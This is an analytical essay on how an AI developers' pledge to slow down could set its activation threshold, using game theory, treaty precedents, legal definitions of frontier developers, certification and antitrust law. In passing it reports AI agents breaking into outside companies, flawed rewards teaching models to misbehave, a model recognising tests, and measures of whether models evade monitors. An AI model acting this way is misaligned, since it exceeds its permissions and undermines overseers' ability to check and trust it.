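Hong and Karp describe the model as generally producing low participation, even though participants bargain perfectly. Dixit and Olson showed this mainly with numerical examples in which everyone joins with the same probability. With 20 developers and the same payoffs as in the five-developer example, four signers would still be enough to make restraint worthwhile. But each developer would sign with a probability of only about 8%, because each could more easily rely on others to sign. The chance of at least four signing would also be only about 8%, compared with 46% when there are five developers.

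Hong and Lim (2016), in *Voluntary participation in public goods provision with Coasian bargaining*, found that groups in the laboratory fell short of full efficiency, but by somewhat less than the theory predicted. Letting group members talk beforehand helped little.

A developer that intends to stay out benefits from saying so early, because the others must then reach the required number without it. McEvoy's *Not It* tested this with groups of ten students who could see one another's decisions in real time. Each student could join or formally opt out, and nobody paid anything if too few joined. When three members were needed, groups succeeded in 96% of trials, and most of the first decisions were to join. When six were needed and contributing cost more, groups succeeded in 62% of trials, and most of the first decisions were to opt out. In every failed trial, members would have benefited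 if enough students had joined. Because the cost and the required number rose together, the experiment can't separate their effects.

Threatening to exclude a developer that refuses may not help either. Ellingsen and Paltseva (2011), in *Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem*, describe two island families who both want an electricity cable. If they buy a good one together, each gains 8. If one family refuses to contribute, the other buys a cheaper cable and later sells the first family access, because it would lose money by not selling. The family that refused gains 10, and the family that bought the cable gains 5. A pledge that offered its members shared safety tools could have the same problem, because the members might later gain by selling the tools to a developer that had refused to sign.

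### When the bargaining continues

A refusal can also be a first move in bargaining over the terms of joining. In an example in Okada (2018), *Non-cooperative Bargaining for Side Payments Contract*, one of four players stays out and the other three go ahead, but all four could still gain if the outsider joined.

The same thing can happen among the five developers. A pledge of four is worth 8 in total and a pledge of all five is worth 10, so bringing E in adds 2 to share. If they split it equally, A to D each pay E 0.6 to join, which leaves E with 4.4 and the others with 1.4 each. All five then hold back, but E has more than doubled its payoff by refusing first.

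A to D can avoid this by waiting. Okada (2022), in *Global Climate Cooperation without Sanctions*, models repeated talks in which members cannot leave once they join. If A to D go ahead without E, they can expect 1.4 each. If they decline and E joins in the next round on equal terms, they get 2 each. Patient developers would therefore wait, and E's refusal would only delay the pledge. Okada proves that when the parties are patient enough, there is an equilibrium in which all join at once.

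This is the best theoretical defense of a unanimity rule, but its assumptions fit AI companies poorly. A company that fears losing control of its models within a year can't be patient, and one that can rewrite its own commitments can leave.

### A treaty that needs 44 countries

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans all nuclear explosions, and its members have waited 30 years for it to enter into force. UNODA's *History of the Treaty* explains that Article XIV requires all 44 countries listed in an annex to ratify it first. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *CTBT At Fourteen* (2010) identifies them as countries that took part in the negotiations, and Global Issues' *UN chief appeals for countries to sign nuclear test-ban treaty* (2021) describes them as holders of nuclear technology. There was a good reason to name them, since a country that could build a bomb and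 stayed outside might give the others a reason to resume testing, but doing so also gave each of the 44 a veto.

The negotiators had already faced a similar rule in the Conference on Disarmament, a Geneva body that decides by consensus. According to IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026), the talks ended in August 1996 without unanimity. The UN General Assembly adopted the treaty by a vote the next month, but the treaty still contained a unanimity rule for taking effect.

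OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)* counts 187 signatories, and Tonga became the 179th country to ratify in July 2026. Only 35 of the necessary 44 have done so. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) lists the other nine:

- The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified.
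- India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed.
- Russia ratified the treaty but revoked its ratification in 2023.

Nine required ratifications are missing, so no country can bring the treaty into force alone. Even if the United States ratified, the treaty would not take effect, so each country can refuse without being the only obstacle. Russia's reversal had little legal effect because eight other required ratifications were already missing. Bjertén (2025) reported in *The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Languishes Amidst Geopolitical Standoffs* that governments at the fourteenth conference meant to help bring the treaty into force said developments since 2023 had put that goal in jeopardy.

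By 2021, 36 of the 44 had ratified, including Russia, so the treaty would have taken effect under a threshold of 35. It would have bound Russia, France and the United Kingdom, but not the United States or China.

The treaty has still been of some use without being in force. Countries have carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests since 1945 but fewer than 12 in the past three decades. India and Pakistan tested in 1998 and North Korea from 2006 to 2017, and none of the three had signed. IPPNW says all the signatories comply with the treaty. The signatories also support a global network that monitors for explosions, although members can't demand an on-site inspection until the treaty is in force.

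The treaty may not account for all of this restraint, since several nuclear powers had stopped testing before it opened for signature. The restraint is also less secure than those numbers suggest. In late 2025 the United States and Russia threatened to resume testing, and Trump accused Russia and China of already testing, which they deny. The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026) reported that funding problems threatened the monitoring.

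A dormant AI pledge could support a similar norm, but probably a weaker one. Distant sensors can detect a nuclear explosion, whereas a developer can train a model without outsiders noticing. Signatories of the test ban also refrain from testing although the treaty isn't in force, while AI developers want an activation condition so that they can avoid restraining themselves before their pledge takes effect.

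### Ways around a holdout

A pledge could require all five signatures until a deadline and accept four after it. Suppose the pledge ends a year from now, whenever it takes effect. With a deadline at three months, E gets 4 × 9/12 = 3 by refusing, which is more than the 2 it gets by signing. With a deadline at seven months, refusing brings E only 4 × 5/12, or about 1.7, so E signs at once.

The same deadline helps if E's cost is 6 and it never signs, because A to D still get five months of restraint, worth about 0.4 to each, after racing for seven months. But if Amodei is right to fear a disaster within 6 to 12 months, a delay long enough to deter E could be unsafe.

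**Provisional application.** Parties to a treaty can agree to apply it before it enters into force. If A to D did this with full restraint, they would get 1 each while E got 4 and had no reason to end the wait. Provisional application works better for measures that prepare developers to slow down without slowing them, such as admitting evaluators or building the tools to verify a slowdown. The test ban's monitoring network similarly operates before the ban is in force.

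**Leaving out the least willing.** If the pledge names only A to D, E loses its veto. But each of the other four now has a veto, because three signers only break even. If the drafters excuse whoever objects most, developers also have a reason to seem reluctant. This remedy is safest when the excluded developer is too far behind to overtake the others.

**Concessions.** Okada notes that countries with high costs may lose by joining a climate agreement, so the members have to offer them transfers. Whether a transfer is worth making depends on what happens without it. If E's cost is 6 and the others can go ahead alone, E's signature is worth 1 to each of them, or 4 in total. But joining would cut E's payoff from 4 to −1, so E would need a transfer of at least 5, and A to D are better off going ahead without E.

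If E would take business worth 2 from each of A to D, a four-member pledge is no longer worthwhile for them. A complete pledge would give A to D a total of 8 and cost E only 1, so any payment to E between 1 and 8 would leave all five at least as well off as with no pledge. Within that range, E has a strong incentive to exaggerate its costs. The drafters could tie the concession to something they can check, such as a developer's debts, and offer it to every developer that qualifies. A later starting date for smaller companies would avoid direct payments but let those companies keep racing for longer.

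**Disadvantages for outsiders.** The Montreal Protocol forbids members to trade the chemicals it controls with non-members, and also restricts imports of products containing them. A country that stayed out therefore lost suppliers and customers, and its losses grew as more countries joined. The restrictions also made it harder for companies to escape the rules by moving production to a non-member country.

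The table applies this idea to the five developers. Once the pledge is in effect, an outsider loses 0.7 for each signer that refuses to deal with it.

| Others holding back | A joins | A stays out, no penalty | A stays out, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 1.2 |

Without an activation condition, the penalty doesn't help a pledge get started, because the first three developers still do better by staying out. It works much better with a quorum of four, because nobody has to hold back until four have signed, and the fifth then gains by joining them. If E's cost is 6, E still stays out but can't stop the others.

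The penalty has its own drawbacks. Okada warns that trade sanctions may fail or start a trade war, and that each member would prefer to let the others impose them. AI developers also have less to withhold from one another than trading countries do, so most of the pressure would have to come from governments, cloud companies and large customers, whose cooperation the signers can't promise.

Silence can count as consent if the parties agree to that in advance. McEvoy points out that new World Health Organization regulations take effect for every member that doesn't explicitly reject them. A similar rule would force a reluctant AI developer to refuse in public, but the developers would first have to give some organization the power to propose terms that bind them by default.

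### Which AI developers could block a pledge

Public statements are weak evidence of how a company would act, because companies risk little by making them. They still give some indication of which developers might refuse.

OpenAI seems fairly willing to slow down. In July Altman told reporters that pacing AI development was "in everyone's interest", and Axios reported that OpenAI had paused model training after its agents broke into outside companies. Anthropic was the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism, but Amodei has since called stopping undesirable, so Anthropic might sign a pledge to slow down but block a pledge to stop. Hassabis endorsed the direction of Amodei's plan but left the details open. Google DeepMind would presumably need its parent company's approval to sign.

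Musk agreed with Amodei in September, but xAI, now SpaceXAI, has the least compute of the five and could lose the most from a pledge that froze the current ranking. Meta is the hardest to predict. Zuckerberg signed the White House Accord, and the chief scientist of Meta's AI division signed the employees' statement, but nobody from Meta was among the company leaders who endorsed slower development in September. If any of the five refused, it would most likely be Meta, followed by SpaceXAI, though Meta's silence and SpaceXAI's trailing position are weak evidence for this.

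The table shows what would happen under each rule if they did refuse, using Epoch AI's central estimates of compute at the end of 2025. The last row uses the steep schedule of waiting periods, with a maximum of 90 days.

| Rule | Who can block it alone | If Meta refuses | If Meta and SpaceXAI refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five must sign | Any of the five | It fails | It fails |
| Any four of the five | Nobody | The other four must all sign | It fails |
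| Two-thirds of the five's compute | Nobody | The others hold 84%, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each gain a veto | The other three hold 74% and must all sign |
| Steep schedule | Nobody | The wait falls from 90 days to 36 | The wait falls to 9 days |

A compute threshold therefore depends least on Meta and SpaceXAI, the two companies that seem most likely to refuse. But the other three developers might not want to use one. Together, Meta and SpaceXAI would still have about a quarter of the five developers' compute, and if the May estimate of the gap between labs is right, either could overtake the signers during a year-long pause. OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic might then refuse too, even if each would have signed a pledge that all five joined.

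Chinese developers make a refusal harder to interpret. Including Alibaba and DeepSeek in a pledge that requires unanimity would give each a veto, and none of the September endorsements came from a Chinese company. If the pledge leaves them out, an American developer can refuse by arguing that slowing down would hand the lead to China, a fear that Axios attributes to both American labs and policymakers. The developer might believe this, or it might want a concession or hope to benefit from other companies' restraint without slowing down itself. It would give better evidence of its motives by offering to sign if Chinese companies did too and specifying what proof of their restraint it would accept.

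## Who counts as a frontier developer

Under a unanimity rule, Alibaba can block the pledge from taking effect only if it counts as a frontier developer. A threshold of two-thirds of compute can't be calculated until someone decides whose compute makes up the total. Drafters can name the companies or include every developer above a set level of training compute, revenue or measured capability.

Governments have already defined frontier developers in their AI laws, but a poor definition does more harm in a pledge. A developer left out of a pledge may overtake the signers, whereas leaving it out of a disclosure law means the public learns less about that company. A company included unnecessarily in a law has to do extra paperwork, but if it is included in a pledge that requires unanimity, it can stop the pledge from taking effect.

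### Three legal definitions

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. This total includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as pretraining (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained such a model or begun to train one. Intended compute counts too, so a company can qualify before it finishes a training run. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the law's duties apply only to developers that meet both the compute and revenue thresholds.

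A California Assembly committee first set the revenue threshold at $100 million to avoid overburdening startups. A later Assembly analysis lists the increase to $500 million among several concessions to the bill's opponents. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the law's purpose as generating evidence about AI risks for future policy. Companies design and disclose their own safety practices, and the state checks what they report.

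The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in 2025, covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power for training. Governor Kathy Hochul's amendments replaced that test with a revenue threshold like California's. *Regulating the Frontier* (AEI, 2026) counts Illinois as the third state with a frontier AI law.

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which include models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because capability is hard to measure, the act presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A company can try to rebut this presumption, and the European Commission can classify a model below the threshold as having systemic risk after considering its benchmark results, number of users and other evidence.

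| Law | Compute line | Test of company size | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for most duties | Gather evidence about risks and spare small companies |
| RAISE Act, New York, as amended | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million | Make large developers publish safety plans and report incidents |
| AI Act, European Union | 10^25, as a presumption | None | Identify models that need extra safeguards |

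### Models below the compute line

Kaplan said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train. This is a serious problem for the two American compute thresholds, because some of the models below the threshold had advanced the frontier. According to backslashN, Anthropic later clarified that its figure includes reinforcement learning, so it counts the same training stages as California's threshold does.

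The threshold probably still covers Anthropic, because one large enough training run makes a company a frontier developer. Kaplan's statement covered only "most" models, and a commenter replying to backslashN thought that Anthropic's largest, Mythos and Fable, could have used more compute. But a company that trained only models like Anthropic's smaller ones could stay near the frontier without ever qualifying. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026), a detailed Chinese account of the post, reports that Kaplan expects this to become possible even for a developer that doesn't limit the speed of its research.

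As algorithms improve, developers need less compute to reach a given capability, so a fixed compute threshold covers fewer of the models it was meant to cover. In an example from Anthropic's safety policy, algorithms become three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 3.3 × 10^25 next year and 1.1 × 10^25 the year after. To keep covering models of the same capability, the threshold would have to fall to a tenth of its original level in a little over two years.

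Anthropic has urged lawmakers since June to lower the threshold to 10^25 operations. David Sacks objected that this is about 100 times below the 10^27 operations associated with leading models, and that compliance costs would favor well-funded laboratories over smaller ones, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Kaplan's disclosure, four days later, weakens the first objection, because the proposed threshold is less than 10 times below what Anthropic used for most of the year's Claude models. The objection about compliance costs still matters for a law, but it matters less for a pledge, because the signers need to include any small developer that could overtake them.

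A better compute line might count all the compute a developer uses for research in a year instead of only its largest training run. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, since developers also need it to run experiments and generate training data. A developer that ran a thousand experiments of 10^24 operations each would use 10^27 in total without any of them crossing California's line. Outsiders can't see these totals today, but Dean and Larsen's proposed disclosures would include them. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also proposes publishing how developers divide their compute among uses.

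### What Kaplan proposes to measure instead

Kaplan would keep pretraining loss, the measure Pachocki suggested, as an early warning because a developer can measure it before reinforcement learning begins. But it does not reflect the capabilities that reinforcement learning adds, so he regards it as "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*).

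Kaplan also argues that limiting pretraining alone could make AI less safe, because developers would compensate with heavier reinforcement learning. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a flaw in how one rewards a model can teach the model to misbehave. In automated audits of four recent Claude models, the smallest scored 3.19 and the largest 2.67, where lower scores mean less misaligned behavior. Kaplan treats this as preliminary evidence, partly because the largest model was also the most likely to recognize that it was being tested.

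He therefore proposes combining three further measures:

- a capability score for the finished model, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index;
- tests of whether the model can evade the systems that monitor it;
- the extent to which AI is speeding up AI research, and how much of that work people still oversee.

Outside evaluators working within each company would check the results, including those for unreleased models.

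Kaplan designed these measures to decide when to hold a model back, but the first and third could also help decide which developers belong in a pledge. The second is less useful for this because a developer whose models are easy to monitor could still overtake the signers. A capability score is also harder to manipulate than loss, because a developer wanting to stay off the list would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results.

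### From a score to a lag in months

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from 37 benchmarks, according to Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* It uses item response theory, a method that examiners use to compare students who sat different tests. Each benchmark *b* has a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*, and each model has a capability *C*. The model's expected score is

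1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))).

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If the slope is 0.1, a model 10 points stronger should score about 73%. Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, so it can compare two models tested on different benchmarks as long as results from enough other models link those benchmarks. The testing firm Artificial Analysis computes its index more simply, as a weighted average of results on tests it runs itself.

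The choice of index can affect which company appears to lead. In September, Epoch AI's *AI software progress* put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first with 166 points, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Anthropic's own index, which uses hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 179.4 and OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra 176.4. But Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's model in its public one. Scores on the two indices are also not directly comparable, according to *Epoch AI*, an outside page of notes. A pledge should therefore use an index that no developer controls.

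A developer's lag is the time since the leader first reached the developer's current score. If the leader's score rises by 13.6 points a year, a developer 6.8 points behind has a lag of six months. If it rises twice as fast, the same gap means a lag of three months. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before, so drafters who rely on an old pace could overestimate an outsider's lag.

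A lag measured this way is the time since the leader was at the outsider's level. The outsider may need more or less time than that to catch up. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterward. A developer that lacked the new methods and kept improving at the earlier pace would need about three and a half years to match six months of OpenAI's recent progress. This estimate probably overstates the difficulty of catching up, because METR saw no similar acceleration in the ECI. An outsider could also catch up faster than the leader advanced if it could copy published methods.

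### A six-month lag and a twelve-month pause

Suppose that developers A to E all pause for twelve months, while a sixth developer, F, which is six months behind them, does not sign. The table shows what happens if F works at half the signers' earlier pace, at the same pace, or at one and a half times that pace. The last column gives F's lead in months of progress at the signers' earlier pace.

| F's pace | F catches up after | F's lead when the pause ends |
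|---|---|---|
| Half | 12 months | 0 |
| The same | 6 months | 6 months |
| One and a half times | 4 months | 12 months |

An outsider with a lag of *L* months and a relative pace of *s* catches up after *L*/*s* months. If the pause is longer than that, the outsider will be ahead when it ends.

F catches up halfway through the year, then advances the frontier at the same pace as before while the signers are still holding back. If each signer's cost of 3 builds up evenly over the year, half of it, or 1.5, comes after F has caught up. The signers could delay the frontier just as much by pausing for only six months.

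The same limit applies if the signers slow down instead of stopping. As long as F keeps its pace, they can't delay the frontier by more than F's lag. If they work at half speed for twelve months, they make six months of progress, and F catches up at the end. The frontier is again six months behind where it would have been.

The list of signers therefore determines how long a pause can usefully last. The next table applies this to real developers, using the estimates above: the May ECI scores for Meta and xAI, Epoch AI's comparison for Z.ai, and Scher and colleagues' forecasts for China and the rest of the world. It assumes that non-signers keep advancing at the pace on which those estimates are based.

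| Developers that pause | First outsider to catch up | Longest useful pause |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind | Meta or SpaceXAI | About 4 to 5 months |
| Those three plus Meta and SpaceXAI | A Chinese developer | About 6 months |
| Those five plus the leading Chinese developers | A developer in another country | About 2 years |

These figures come from different measures and dates, so any of them could be wrong by several months. If they are roughly right, adding Meta and SpaceXAI would lengthen the useful pause only slightly, while adding the Chinese developers as well could make it about four times as long. A pledge to pause for three months may need only the three leaders, but a pledge to pause for a year needs Chinese developers to take part or be slowed down in some other way.

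Amodei's proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days after training each model falls between these cases. Each wait is short, but the delays add up over successive models. By Lifland's estimates, the waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by less than Meta's lag, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about as much as that lag. If only the three leaders adopted it, Meta or SpaceXAI might overtake them before AI could do that work.

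Kaplan's disclosure could also shorten the longest of these pauses. Another commenter replying to backslashN concluded that secret projects would be easier than the designers of one proposed international agreement had assumed, and that a pause could not last as long. If a dangerous model takes less compute, a developer in a third country can more easily hide the chips it needs.

### Internal models, newcomers and suppliers

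Public scores can substantially understate a developer's position because they leave out unreleased models. In November, Anthropic's best internal model scored 186.3 on the company's own index, 6.9 points above Fable 5.2. That gap is larger than the 4.7 points between Fable 5 in June and Fable 5.1 in August. If a pledge counted only released models, a company that stopped releasing them could drop off the list while it kept advancing. *SB 53* addresses part of this problem by giving large frontier developers a way to send the state confidential summaries of the risks from internal use of their models. A pledge would need evaluators who could also report how capable those models were.

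**Newcomers.** Suppose a startup has $10 billion from investors and no customers. Under SB 53, it becomes a frontier developer when it starts a large enough training run, but it becomes a large frontier developer only in the year after its revenue passes $500 million. It might reach the frontier before then. It can also start from an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download. If the best such model is six months behind the frontier, a well-funded newcomer can begin about six months behind too. The drafters of a long pause therefore can't assume that the next competitor already exists.

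California counts affiliates' revenue when deciding whether a company is a large frontier developer, so SpaceX's income from rockets and satellites helps xAI qualify even if xAI itself sells little. A pledge should likewise bind the parent company and all its affiliates. Otherwise, SpaceX could sign for one subsidiary and move the research to another.

Mergers can also change the activation condition. Suppose a pledge needs four of the five developers, and D and E merge before signing. Only four companies remain, so the quorum becomes a unanimity rule. The drafters could avoid this by counting the merged company's signature twice, but that would give it a veto, since the other three companies could supply only three of the four required signatures.

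**Chip makers and cloud hosts.** Nvidia signed the White House Accord, but it mainly supplies chips. Although it trains some models, counting its signature toward a quorum would let the pledge take effect with one fewer of the developers that matter most. Nvidia would also have to exercise restraint differently, by withholding chips. Amazon and Microsoft rent computing power to developers and also train models, so they could have duties both as hosts and as developers.

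Suppliers can still help a pledge by slowing an outsider down. If chip makers and cloud hosts cut F's pace in half, F needs twelve months to close a six-month gap, and the five developers can pause for the whole year without F overtaking them. That achieves much of what F's signature would, as long as F has no other source of chips.

The signers could apply the same approach to Chinese developers through export controls. Amodei wants the United States to seek coordination with China on AI safety while keeping its export controls. These aims may conflict, since a Chinese developer has less reason to sign a pledge with companies whose government is restricting its access to chips.

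The pledge could instead leave out Chinese developers and let the signers resume if one gets too close. Suppose the signers could resume once a Chinese developer was within two months of them. If the nearest one started six months behind and kept the same pace, the pause would end after four months. Such a clause would prevent that developer from overtaking the signers and make American companies less afraid to sign. But it would let one outsider end the pause, and it would give any signer that wanted to resume a reason to exaggerate Chinese progress.

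### Fixing or updating the list

The May proposal for a researchers' pledge named Alibaba and DeepSeek but not Z.ai, which developed the open model that Epoch AI ranks highest. A list of names is easy to understand, but it can omit an important competitor from the start and becomes less accurate as new competitors appear.

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* sets criteria for revising the state's definitions. The Department of Technology must consider whether a company can tell in advance whether the law will cover it, how simple that determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it. The table applies similar tests to the four ways of drawing up a list for a pledge.

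| Method | Can a company tell in advance? | Can outsiders check? | Who could be missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named companies | Yes | Yes | Newcomers |
| Training compute | Yes, when it plans the run | Roughly | Developers with efficient methods |
| Revenue | Yes, if the rule uses last year's accounts | Yes, for listed companies | Well-funded laboratories with few customers |
| Measured capability | Only after testing its models | Yes, for released models | Developers that keep their best models private |

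A list of named developers works best for deciding when a pledge takes effect, because every signer knows whose signatures are missing. If the list could change before the pledge took effect, a reluctant developer could delay the pledge by arguing that another developer should be added. Suppose a pledge needs signatures from every listed developer, A to E. A to D have signed, and E is about to sign when the drafters add F. E's signature is no longer enough to bring the pledge into effect, and F can block it by refusing to sign.

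Once the pledge is in force, measured capability is the better basis for adding developers, because it is the closest measure of who could overtake the signers. Compute and revenue could identify which companies need testing. Reviews must be frequent, since a developer six months behind could catch up between annual reviews. California's schedule would be too slow. According to State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, the department must make its first recommendations by 1 January 2027 and new ones every year, and the legislature must then act on them. An earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation, but lawmakers removed that power. The European Commission can change its compute threshold through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the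 member states' governments object.

No legislature can amend a pledge among companies, so its drafters must decide who can change the list of frontier developers. If every signer has to agree, any of them can keep a partner or a favored newcomer off the list. If a majority is enough, the signers could add a small rival to impose a burden on it that they can bear more easily. It would be safer to agree on a formula before anyone signs, such as "any developer within six months of the best model", and have an outside body apply it every three months. Adding a developer to the list would not oblige it to sign, so the pledge must also specify what happens if it refuses. The signers could shorten their pause to match how far behind that developer is, or ask suppliers to slow it down.

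## Certifying that the threshold is met, and whether rivals may lawfully agree one

Two signers can accept the same activation condition and still disagree about whether enough developers have joined. If A believes the last necessary signature has arrived and the others don't, A holds back alone and ends at −2. A pledge therefore needs someone with authority to announce that it binds and from what date.

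### What a certifier has to check

The certifier first checks that each signature binds the developer. A signature from the head of Google DeepMind, for example, might not commit its parent company. With a quorum of four, one invalid signature leaves three real participants, who only break even. If two signatures are invalid, the two remaining participants each get a payoff of −1.

Every developer must also have signed the same text. If D adds an exception for models it builds for the armed forces, all four have signed, but D has promised less than A, B and C. The Montreal, Kyoto and Paris agreements forbid such reservations, and an AI pledge could do the same.

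A weighted threshold takes much more work to certify. In the version of the example where the developers differ in size, A, B and E together hold 68 of 100 units of compute, just over two-thirds. But if A really has 30 units instead of 35, the three hold 63 of 95, or 66.3%, which is just under two-thirds, and the pledge should not take effect. The certifier also needs figures for C and D, which have not signed and have no duty to open their records.

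The signers must then start together. If the payoffs in the example cover a year, a developer that starts one month before everyone else loses about 0.17, and each of its rivals gains about 0.08. The pledge should also make the certifier's decision final, so that a developer that regrets signing can't keep disputing the count.

### Who could do the job

A depositary, usually a government or an international organization, keeps a treaty's original text, receives and counts ratifications, and announces when the treaty takes effect. The UN Secretary-General does this for the Kyoto Protocol, so Russia delivered its ratification to Kofi Annan, then Secretary-General. A depositary doesn't investigate anything, but one could still apply the Paris Agreement's emissions threshold because the agreement relied on figures that countries had reported by the day they adopted it. The depositary only had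 to add them up.

| Candidate | What it could establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Depositary, such as a law firm or university | Signatures, matching terms and the date | Cannot check compute or capability |
| Industry body, such as the Frontier Model Forum | The same, plus shared definitions | Depends on the companies it would certify |
| Auditor working for all signers | Signers' compute and capability | Has no access to developers that refuse to sign |
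| Government agency | All of these, if a law lets it demand figures | May favor or oppose the pledge for political reasons |

The agency's weakness is a practical concern in the United States. President Trump has promised to name someone to oversee the White House Accord, but he has also called efforts to limit AI part of a "conspiracy" (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). An official who shared that view could refuse to certify that the threshold had been met.

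A unanimity rule or a quorum needs only a depositary to count signatures. A weighted threshold could also use an auditor, who would fix each developer's share as of a past date before anyone signed, using outside estimates for companies that refused access. The depositary would then add up the shares as signatures arrived. The shares might be slightly wrong, but every developer would know in advance which combinations of signatories would meet the threshold.

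### What evaluators can see inside AI companies

By late 2026 outside evaluators were working with both Anthropic and OpenAI. ABC News reported that under Amodei's plan they would have offices, access badges and company laptops. But their job is to check safety practices. OpenAI's four assessors have described tasks that concern how models behave, how they work internally and how the company tests them. None of those tasks involves counting chips or recording how much compute goes to research.

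METR is the closest match for the role of certifier, since it works with both companies and has already studied confidential evidence at Anthropic. A certifier could similarly review private numbers and publish only whether the signers had reached the threshold.

But access to two companies isn't enough to calculate anyone's share. Suppose OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed, and METR confirmed that Epoch AI's central estimates for the first two were exactly right. If the central estimates for the other three developers were also right, the signers would hold 74% of the five developers' compute. If Google DeepMind were at the bottom of its range, and Meta and SpaceXAI at the top of theirs, the signers would hold 63%. If Google DeepMind were at the top and the other two at the bottom, they would hold 83%. Neither extreme is likely, but a certifier using these figures could not rule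 out that the signers had missed a two-thirds threshold.

Embedded evaluators have a clearer advantage in measuring capability, because they could test models that a company has not released. They would need to run the same tests at every company and give each model the same computing time per question. The results could show whether a developer was close enough to the leader to belong on the list, but not what share of capability it held.

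### The wait between meeting the threshold and starting

Treaties rarely take effect on the day they meet their conditions. The Paris Agreement took effect 30 days later, the Kyoto Protocol and the nuclear weapons ban about 90 days later, and the Hong Kong Convention two years later. Governments use the delay to pass laws and prepare officials. AI developers could use a similar delay to check the signatures, admit evaluators and decide what to do with training runs already in progress.

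If the five developers' pledge ends on a fixed date a year from now, a 90-day wait removes about a quarter of the restraint, and each signer's gain falls from 2 to about 1.5. Amodei estimates that a disaster becomes possible in 6 to 12 months, and 90 days is between a quarter and half of that time.

Developers might also race harder while they wait, for example by moving compute from customers to research. If they worked a third faster for three months, they would make four months of progress, and a twelve-month pause would delay the frontier by only eleven months. A pledge could prevent some of this racing with a standstill clause that forbids new large training runs from the day the threshold is met, while the other duties start later.

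Signers shouldn't be able to withdraw during the wait. Otherwise, if five developers signed under a quorum of four, one could leave and free-ride on the rest. The certifier should also measure shares on the day the signers reach the threshold, not again when the pledge starts. If shares were measured again and the signers held 68 of 100 units of compute, outsiders could stop a pledge with a two-thirds threshold from taking effect by adding slightly more than 2 units.

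### Why a slowdown agreement may be illegal

Even if the threshold is certified as met, the pledge might be unlawful. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". As Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits to competition against their harm. Courts treat a few kinds as illegal *per se*, without considering any justification. Agreements to limit output are a standard example, and a pledge to stop developing or releasing products is, in form, such an agreement.

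Safety may not be a defense even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition produces better results, so the engineers could not ask a court to decide otherwise for their own profession.

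AI developers could argue that their case is different because the harm they fear would fall mostly on people who are not their customers. Felstead thinks a court might therefore be more lenient toward a monitored pause triggered by test results. But a company's lawyers must also consider years of litigation, triple damages, class actions, and state attorneys general who can sue even if federal agencies do not. In the example, a complete pledge is worth 2 to each developer, so a 20% chance of losing a case that costs 10 would cancel the gain. A four-member pledge is worth only 1, so a 10% chance would cancel it.

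The features that make a pledge work also make it easier to prosecute. Felstead observes that commitments, duties to notify rivals, verification and penalties all help prove that an agreement exists and what its terms are. An activation condition does the same, since "I will hold back if you do" is close to the definition of an agreement.

That weakens one attraction of an assurance contract, that signers are supposed to lose nothing if it fails. A plaintiff could argue that the signed text was already an illegal agreement before it took effect. Damages would be hard to prove while every developer kept racing, but the legal fees alone could deter a developer from signing if it expected a rival to refuse.

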